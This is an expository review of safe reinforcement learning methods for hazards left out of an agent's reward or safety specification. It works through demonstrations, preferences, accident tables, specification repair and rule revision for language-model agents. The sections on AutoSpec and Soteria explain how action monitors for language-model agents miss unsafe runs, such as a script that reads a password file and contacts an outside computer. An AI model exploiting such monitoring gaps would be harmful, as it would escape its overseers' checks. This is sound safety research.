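There seems to be no published experiment that compares the harm done by agents trained with a penalty, a constraint or a shield when the hazard is missing from the reward, cost function and safety specification. One may exist under another description, but the closest known studies each lack part of this design. The SafeLife experiments measured damage that was not part of the task reward, but they compared only penalties. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes agents that learn about hidden costs and write safety rules in plain language, but these agents receive a warning signal when they have done something dangerous.

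*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing methods with deliberately wrong shaping signals and in situations kept out of training. Withholding a hazard from training would apply the same idea to safety. CRAX would be a convenient starting point because Tomilin and colleagues built its costs from separate parts. In the Circle task, for example, researchers could remove the cost for leaving the arena but still record each time the agent leaves.

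The result would depend strongly on where the hidden hazard is. In the delivery robot example, suppose the glass display could stand on either route A or route B without changing the task returns, and the robot breaks one pane each time it passes the display.

| Safety method | Panes broken per trip, glass on B | Panes broken per trip, glass on A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
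| Slip penalty, weight 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Slip budget of 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Shield against wet floor | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Slip and reachability penalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three methods that cover only slips look harmful in one layout and protective in the other. If both layouts are equally likely, these methods are no better or worse for the glass than no safety method. Real hazards may not be spread so evenly. If clutter and spills occur together, for instance, avoiding one would help with the other. The experiment would therefore need many layouts, preferably copied from real places.

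The comparison would also have to separate the type of method from its strictness. The slip budget allows 0.2 slips per trip, while the shield brings them down to 0.1. Researchers could adjust each method until all produced the same rate of listed harm, then compare hidden harm and task return. They would have to choose every setting without using data on hidden harm, since designers facing an unknown hazard would have none. A second version of each agent, trained with the hidden hazard on its list, would show how much harm the omission caused.

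Researchers could run each version under both the original and altered dynamics to separate specification errors from prediction errors. They should count harm during training as well as afterwards, since a method that learns from damage may do most of its harm early. The tests would also have to be long. If the hidden harm occurs once in 1,000 trips, researchers would need about 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to tell two methods apart.

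## Adding a missing hazard after it appears

People usually learn of an omitted hazard after it has done some harm. In the simplest case, they know exactly what went wrong and can specify it. When staff report the broken display, engineers can add the floor beside it to the shield's specification, which protects the glass from the next trip onwards. They can instead add breakage to the cost function, but this takes effect only as the robot retrains.

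People can often recognise harm more easily than they can define it. A shopper may know that a robot passed too close to a child without being able to say how much room would have been enough. For harms that no damage signal registers, researchers have developed methods that infer the missing cost function or rule from what people do, which trips they prefer, or which runs they mark as unsafe.

### Inferring what demonstrators avoided

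*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates one approach with an example of two bridges. An agent trained in a simulator takes the lower bridge, which is the quicker way to its goal. In the real world, a lion occupies that bridge, so an expert takes the upper one and earns less reward. An agent that knows the reward and watches the expert can infer that it should avoid the lower bridge, without knowing anything about lions. Unlike inverse reward design, which starts from the reward the designers wrote, this method starts from behaviour that the reward cannot explain.

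The inference assumes that demonstrators favour trips with high returns but never take a forbidden step. If K is the set of forbidden steps, the probability of an allowed trip with return R is

P(trip | K) = exp(βR) / Z(K)

Here β measures how strongly the demonstrators favour higher return, and Z(K) is the sum of exp(βR) over every trip that K allows. A trip with a forbidden step has probability zero. The method selects the K that makes the recorded trips most probable.

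Suppose couriers who know the shopping centre always take route C, and β is 1. The task returns are 10, 9 and 6, as before.

| Forbidden routes | Probability that a courier takes route C |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| B | 1.8% |
| A | 4.7% |
| A and B | 100% |

An earlier method by Scobee and Sastry adds one forbidden step at a time, choosing the one that raises the probability most. Here it would forbid A and then B. The robot would learn to avoid the glass display even though nobody had mentioned glass.

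Checking every step separately is impractical when positions and speeds vary continuously, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network to estimate whether each combination of state and action is allowed. They first train an agent under the current constraints, using the Lagrange multiplier method of Tessler and colleagues. They then compare its trips with the demonstrations and train the network to give lower scores to steps that the agent takes more often than the demonstrators do. They alternate these two stages, with an extra term that favours the fewest constraints that explain the demonstrations.

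In simulation, the method matched the expert on three tasks. In one task, an unconstrained agent stepped back and forth over a single reward tile instead of driving round a track. In the other two, a running robot and a four-legged robot had to stay out of an area behind them, although moving backwards was easier. The researchers then transferred the constraint from the four-legged robot to a simple wheeled robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as an expert. Two simpler methods of learning the constraint also prevented violations in the new robots, but the robots earned less reward than they did with no constraint, probably because the learned constraints were too restrictive.

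### Hazards that nobody had to avoid

The same calculation shows that this method misses hazards on routes that couriers would rarely take even if they were safe. Suppose there is a fourth route, D, a long detour with a task return of 2 that passes another new display. With A and B already forbidden, the probability that a courier takes C is 98.2% if D is allowed and 100% if D is forbidden. The recordings therefore contain almost no evidence about D, and the preference for few constraints favours allowing it. If cleaners later close route C, the robot will take D and break the glass.

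Outdated recordings can do more damage. If couriers used route B before the shop put up its display, any K that forbids B gives those trips a probability of zero, so the method has to treat B as safe. The method can also infer a hazard where there is none. If couriers prefer route C because it passes a coffee stall, the robot would avoid A and B for no good reason.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that estimates the probability p that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones, rather than trying to infer the constraints. As p falls, a penalty of log p gradually replaces the task reward. The penalty is about −0.1 when p is 90% and −4.6 when p is 1%. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the demonstrator's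 action in the most similar recorded state.

SafeQIL would discourage the robot from taking route D simply because no courier went there. Like the filters that block unfamiliar situations, it would also discourage harmless detours. Old recordings of route B would still make that route look safe.

People used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, and none of the demonstrations incurred any constraint cost. The researchers compared SafeQIL with several methods, including a variational one that keeps a probability distribution over possible constraints. The unconstrained agent in the table uses the same basic learning algorithm as SafeQIL.

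| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, variational method | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 63.0 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Drive in a circle | 392.2 | 5.5 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 34.7 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 55.8 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced cost on every task but never came close to the demonstrators' cost of zero, and it earned less reward than they did on three tasks. The variational method was safer than SafeQIL on the circle and button tasks, though its reward on the button task fell to −14.1. On the goal task, the 2021 method with its best published settings had a cost of 62.6, compared with 61.0 for the same learner without constraints, so the inferred constraint made no useful difference. Scattered obstacles are probably much harder to infer from 40 trips than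 the single boundary in the 2021 robot tests. Each result averages only three training runs, and SafeQIL's cost on the button task varied widely between them.

### Learning a cost from people's judgements

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task safely. Comparing two recorded trips is usually easier, and the person does not have to explain the choice. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from such comparisons together with labels that mark each trip as safe or unsafe. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers trip 1 to trip 2 as

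1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are the learned total costs. Training adjusts the cost function until these probabilities match people's choices. A safety label works as a comparison with an imaginary trip exactly at the limit.

A model can get every comparison right and still underestimate the average cost. Suppose the limit on average cost is 25, and that nine trips in ten cost 10 while the tenth costs 200. The average of 29 exceeds the limit. A model that assigns the tenth trip a cost of 60 still ranks and classifies every trip correctly, but its average is only 15. This matters because one accident often leads to others, so a few trips tend to have very large total costs.

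Li and colleagues correct for this with a "dead zone", which makes training push the cost of an unsafe trip past the limit by an extra margin instead of just over it. They compared the result with the standard preference model and with a constrained learner that had the true costs.

| Navigation task | Cost limit | Cost, true cost function | Cost, standard preferences | Cost, dead zone added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
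| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The full method stayed within the limit on all six tasks (these three and three locomotion tasks), while the standard preference model exceeded it on five. The added safety reduced reward only slightly on the goal and button tasks, but by about a fifth on the pushing task. The margin needs tuning because too large a margin makes the agent overcautious.

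The method first learns from stored trips, then from small batches of new trips that people label while the agent trains. Without the new labels, its average costs were 22.7 on the goal task and 37.5 on the pushing task, both over the limit. The new labels could also add a new hazard to the cost function. A reviewer who sees the robot break a pane can mark the trip as unsafe without knowing which features of the scene matter. But at least one trip has to show the harm, and reviewers who see only a map of the robot's path will miss it. The method also assumes that people's labels are correct and consistent.

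Labels on whole trips can be enough to train an agent to avoid a hazard, even without a cost function. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) train an agent to copy good trips and avoid bad ones. They prove that if every trip that breaks an unknown constraint can be identified, a policy will satisfy the constraint if it gives those trips zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Such a policy may be impossible in some environments, for instance when chance alone can cause a violation.

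This guarantee covers only what the reviewers label, so reviewers who look only for the newest hazard can bring back an old one. Suppose a robot takes route A on 20% of trips, B on 70% and C on 10%, and reviewers mark only the trips on B as bad. Removing B and keeping A and C in proportion raises A to 67% and C to 33%. The breakage stops, but the expected number of slips rises from 0.28 to 0.70 per trip.

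### Shields that record accidents

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, build a shield from the agent's own accidents. Whenever an action turns out to be catastrophic, the system adds the state and action to a table, and the shield blocks that combination from then on. The table does not depend on the agent's task, so one robot's accident can protect a whole fleet.

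They tested this in a grid where some squares contained lava in about 6% of episodes, with an enormous number of possible layouts. Agents could not see the lava, only a code for the current layout, so they could not apply what they learned on one square to another. Every method without the table repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes. The agent with the table learned the best route, while an ordinary agent usually learned to stand still because stepping into lava lost the agent 1,000 points and reaching the goal earned only 10. Two risk-averse agents made fewer mistakes than the agent with the table, but they also hardly moved.

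In another test, ten agents shared one table. They learned the best route about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables and made fewer mistakes as a group.

However, the table does not generalise. Suppose the glass display runs along 20 squares of floor, and the robot breaks a pane if it turns towards the glass from any of them. The table may need 20 entries, each added only after the robot breaks a pane. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the table with a neural network that generalises to similar states. They note that the network could also block safe actions, while the table would still prevent exact repeats. Alternatively, an expert who investigates the first accident could write a rule that covers the whole display.

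The system also has to identify which action caused the harm. If a car drives onto ice too fast, the mistake may come several seconds before the crash, and blocking the last action would not help. In the experiments, the environment identified the mistake as soon as it happened. Outside a simulation, engineers or investigators might replay the accident to find when it became unavoidable, as investigators do after aviation accidents.

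### Repairing a specification when its assumptions fail

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025) describes a method that monitors a shield's assumptions about its environment and changes the shield's specification when an assumption fails. GR(1) is a form of temporal logic that separates assumptions about the environment from what the system guarantees if they hold. Computers can build a shield from a GR(1) specification much faster than from one in general temporal logic.

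When the environment breaks an assumption, the agent pauses. A program weakens the assumption just enough to allow what happened, and a solver checks whether a shield can still meet all the guarantees. If so, the solver builds it. If not, the solver produces an example of how the environment could force the agent to break a guarantee, and the program uses such examples to weaken the guarantees until a shield is possible.

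One test involved a mine pump with two rules. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must stay off after methane appears, because pumping could cause an explosion. The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, the repair removed that assumption and left the methane rule unchanged, but weakened the water rule so that it required the pump to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.

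The researchers had to choose which rule to weaken, because the logic did not determine it. They weakened the water rule, assuming that pumping under methane was highly dangerous, but in another mine flooding might be the greater danger. They also wanted high water to clear eventually, which is impossible if the methane never goes away, so they had to assume that methane would repeatedly clear for at least two steps in a row. No finite record can disprove that assumption, so the monitor can only warn when a methane-free period is long overdue.

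After the change, the adaptive shield followed the repaired rules in every test episode. Two constrained learners did so in about 1% of episodes, and a static shield did so in none. The static shield let the agent's own action through whenever the original rules conflicted. The test used the repaired rules, so water that stayed high during a methane leak did not count as a failure.

The other test used Seaquest, the submarine game from the fear experiments. The specification assumed that the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step underwater, but it began to use two once it had 48 units left. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped two goals of reaching divers at certain depths. The adaptive shield then kept the oxygen above zero in every test episode, while a shield based on the original assumption always failed. Two constrained learners also never ran out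 of oxygen, but they scored about 20 points, compared with 59 for the adaptive shield.

In Seaquest, the repair came before any harm because the submarine still had 48 units left when the assumption failed. Such early warning requires an assumption that fails before the accident, and nobody had written one for the glass display. The method can also correct only hazards that were modelled wrongly, not ones that were left out, because it never adds a guarantee. The paper proves that any behaviour that satisfied the old guarantees also satisfies the repaired ones. A repaired shield can still block more actions to protect an existing rule, as it did in Seaquest, where faster oxygen use made some positions unsafe.

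### Revising rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents often run with written rules that check each action. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises these rules using runs that people have marked as safe or unsafe. Each rule combines predicates, small programs that return true or false for an event. For example, one rule flags an operation that deletes files unless the files are temporary.

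AutoSpec first applies the current rules to all the labelled runs and collects the mistakes. It then searches for the smallest combination of predicates that is true in the unsafe runs the rules missed and false in the safe runs they flagged. It uses the result to propose edits, which can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule. It tests each proposal on the labelled runs, keeps the best and repeats until it reaches a target score, finds no further improvement or reaches the limit on rounds.

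In the paper's running example, a rule meant to flag every network call raises false alarms on nine harmless scripts that download software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. AutoSpec then finds an unsafe script that the rule misses because the script reaches the network in an unusual way. This script reads a password file and contacts an outside computer, so AutoSpec adds a rule for that combination.

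The experiments covered simulated household robots and agents that write and run code. The starting rules came from experts.

| Rules | Unsafe runs caught | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, expert | 32.7% | 35 | 0 |
| Household, revised | 94.2% | 3 | 4 |
| Code, expert | 97.4% | 1 | 31 |
| Code, revised | 100% | 0 | 2 |

The experts' household rules never raised a false alarm, but they missed two thirds of the unsafe runs. A user who checked only how often the rules interrupted safe runs would not have noticed the misses.

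The household improvement is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Ma and colleagues describe these as results on held-out runs, but the household figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, so many of those runs were probably used to revise the rules. In a separate test on tasks kept out of the revision, the household rules caught 88.9% of unsafe runs, and a fifth of their alarms were false. The revised code rules raised no false alarms in that test but caught only 91.7% of unsafe runs, compared with the experts' 97.4% on the other set of runs, so the new exceptions may have caused the rules to miss some unsafe code.

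The score that guides the revision also matters. AutoSpec chooses edits mainly by F1, which is

2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

The F1 score is 98/105, or 0.93, with 49 unsafe runs caught, three missed and four false alarms. A missed fire lowers this score as much as a needless interruption does, so designers who consider a missed fire worse would need a score that gives it more weight.

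A more basic limit is the library of predicates, which contains 16 to 24 for each domain. The household library includes predicates for being near a danger zone, handling a fragile object and carrying a liquid. A robot that brushes past a glass display may be doing none of these, in which case labelling cannot produce a rule that catches it. Ma and colleagues point out that mistakes the revision cannot fix show where the library needs a new predicate. A person still has to write that predicate, which might be true whenever the robot is within half a metre of glass.

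### Following every rule and having every rule

High compliance with written rules can hide this problem. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes language-model agents follow a company's policy. Before the agent acts, it writes a plan, and a program tries to prove that every way of carrying out the plan obeys the rules. A monitor then checks each action and blocks any that would break a rule. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent can use the plan to find an alternative.

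On 207 tasks with four language models, agents that used Soteria never broke a written rule, while the best alternative reached 93% compliance. They also completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as agents using the best competing method. These are strong results for enforcement, but they don't measure whether the rules cover everything that could go wrong.

He and colleagues check coverage against the policy document. A language model drafts the formal rules, and people then go through the policy to make sure that every clause about changing data has at least one formal rule if it can be enforced using only a record of the agent's actions. This can reveal a clause that the model overlooked, but it can't reveal a rule that is missing from the policy itself.

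For example, an airline's policy might specify when an agent may cancel a ticket but not cover the case where cancelling a parent's ticket leaves a child to travel alone. Soteria could prove that the cancellation obeys every rule, and the agent's compliance would be 100%. The airline would have to look at complaints and what happened to passengers to find the missing clause. AutoSpec could help if its predicates recorded who was travelling together and reviewers marked runs that left a child alone as unsafe.

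### What each correction requires

The methods differ in how much harm has to happen before they can help. The table assumes the original system did not account for the hazard, except in the row on specification repair, which requires an existing rule.

| Method | Harms needed first | Who or what must notice | Retraining | Can people inspect the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring constraints from demonstrations | None, if demonstrators already avoid the hazard | The demonstrators | Yes | Only by testing, if a neural network stores it |
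| Learning costs from preferences | Usually at least one recorded example | Reviewers who compare or label trips | Yes | Only by testing |
| Recording accidents in a table | One for each state and action | Whoever identifies the action at fault | Not to block a repeat | Yes, entry by entry |
| Repairing a specification | None, if an assumption fails early enough | An automatic monitor | No, but the solver rebuilds the shield | Yes, in a log of changed rules |
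| Revising rules with AutoSpec | At least one unsafe run or rejected action | Users or reviewers | No | Yes, as readable rules |

A missing hazard can sometimes be added before it causes harm. AutoSpec can learn from an action that a user rejects before the agent carries it out, and reviewers can compare simulated trips. Someone must still recognise the danger in time, which is easier when a software agent asks for permission than when a robot is moving through a crowd.

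Reviewers can challenge a correction more easily when they can read it. In a study by Ma and colleagues, ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.8 out of 5 for ease of improvement, compared with 2.7 for a language model that classified runs directly. A reviewer can see an exception for package managers and ask what happens when a package is malicious. With a learned cost, the reviewer would have to think of that case and test it. An entry in an accident table is also readable, but it records only where the accident happened and what the agent did, so a reviewer can't tell from it that the next display is dangerous too.

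Learned costs are more useful than rules when a hazard appears in many forms. A rule that closes the floor beside one display takes effect at once, but only in that shopping centre. A cost function trained on people's labels to recognise glass might also work in other centres, once there are enough examples and the robot has trained on them. Engineers can close the floor first and keep it closed while they collect those examples, preferably in a simulator, where no real glass can break.
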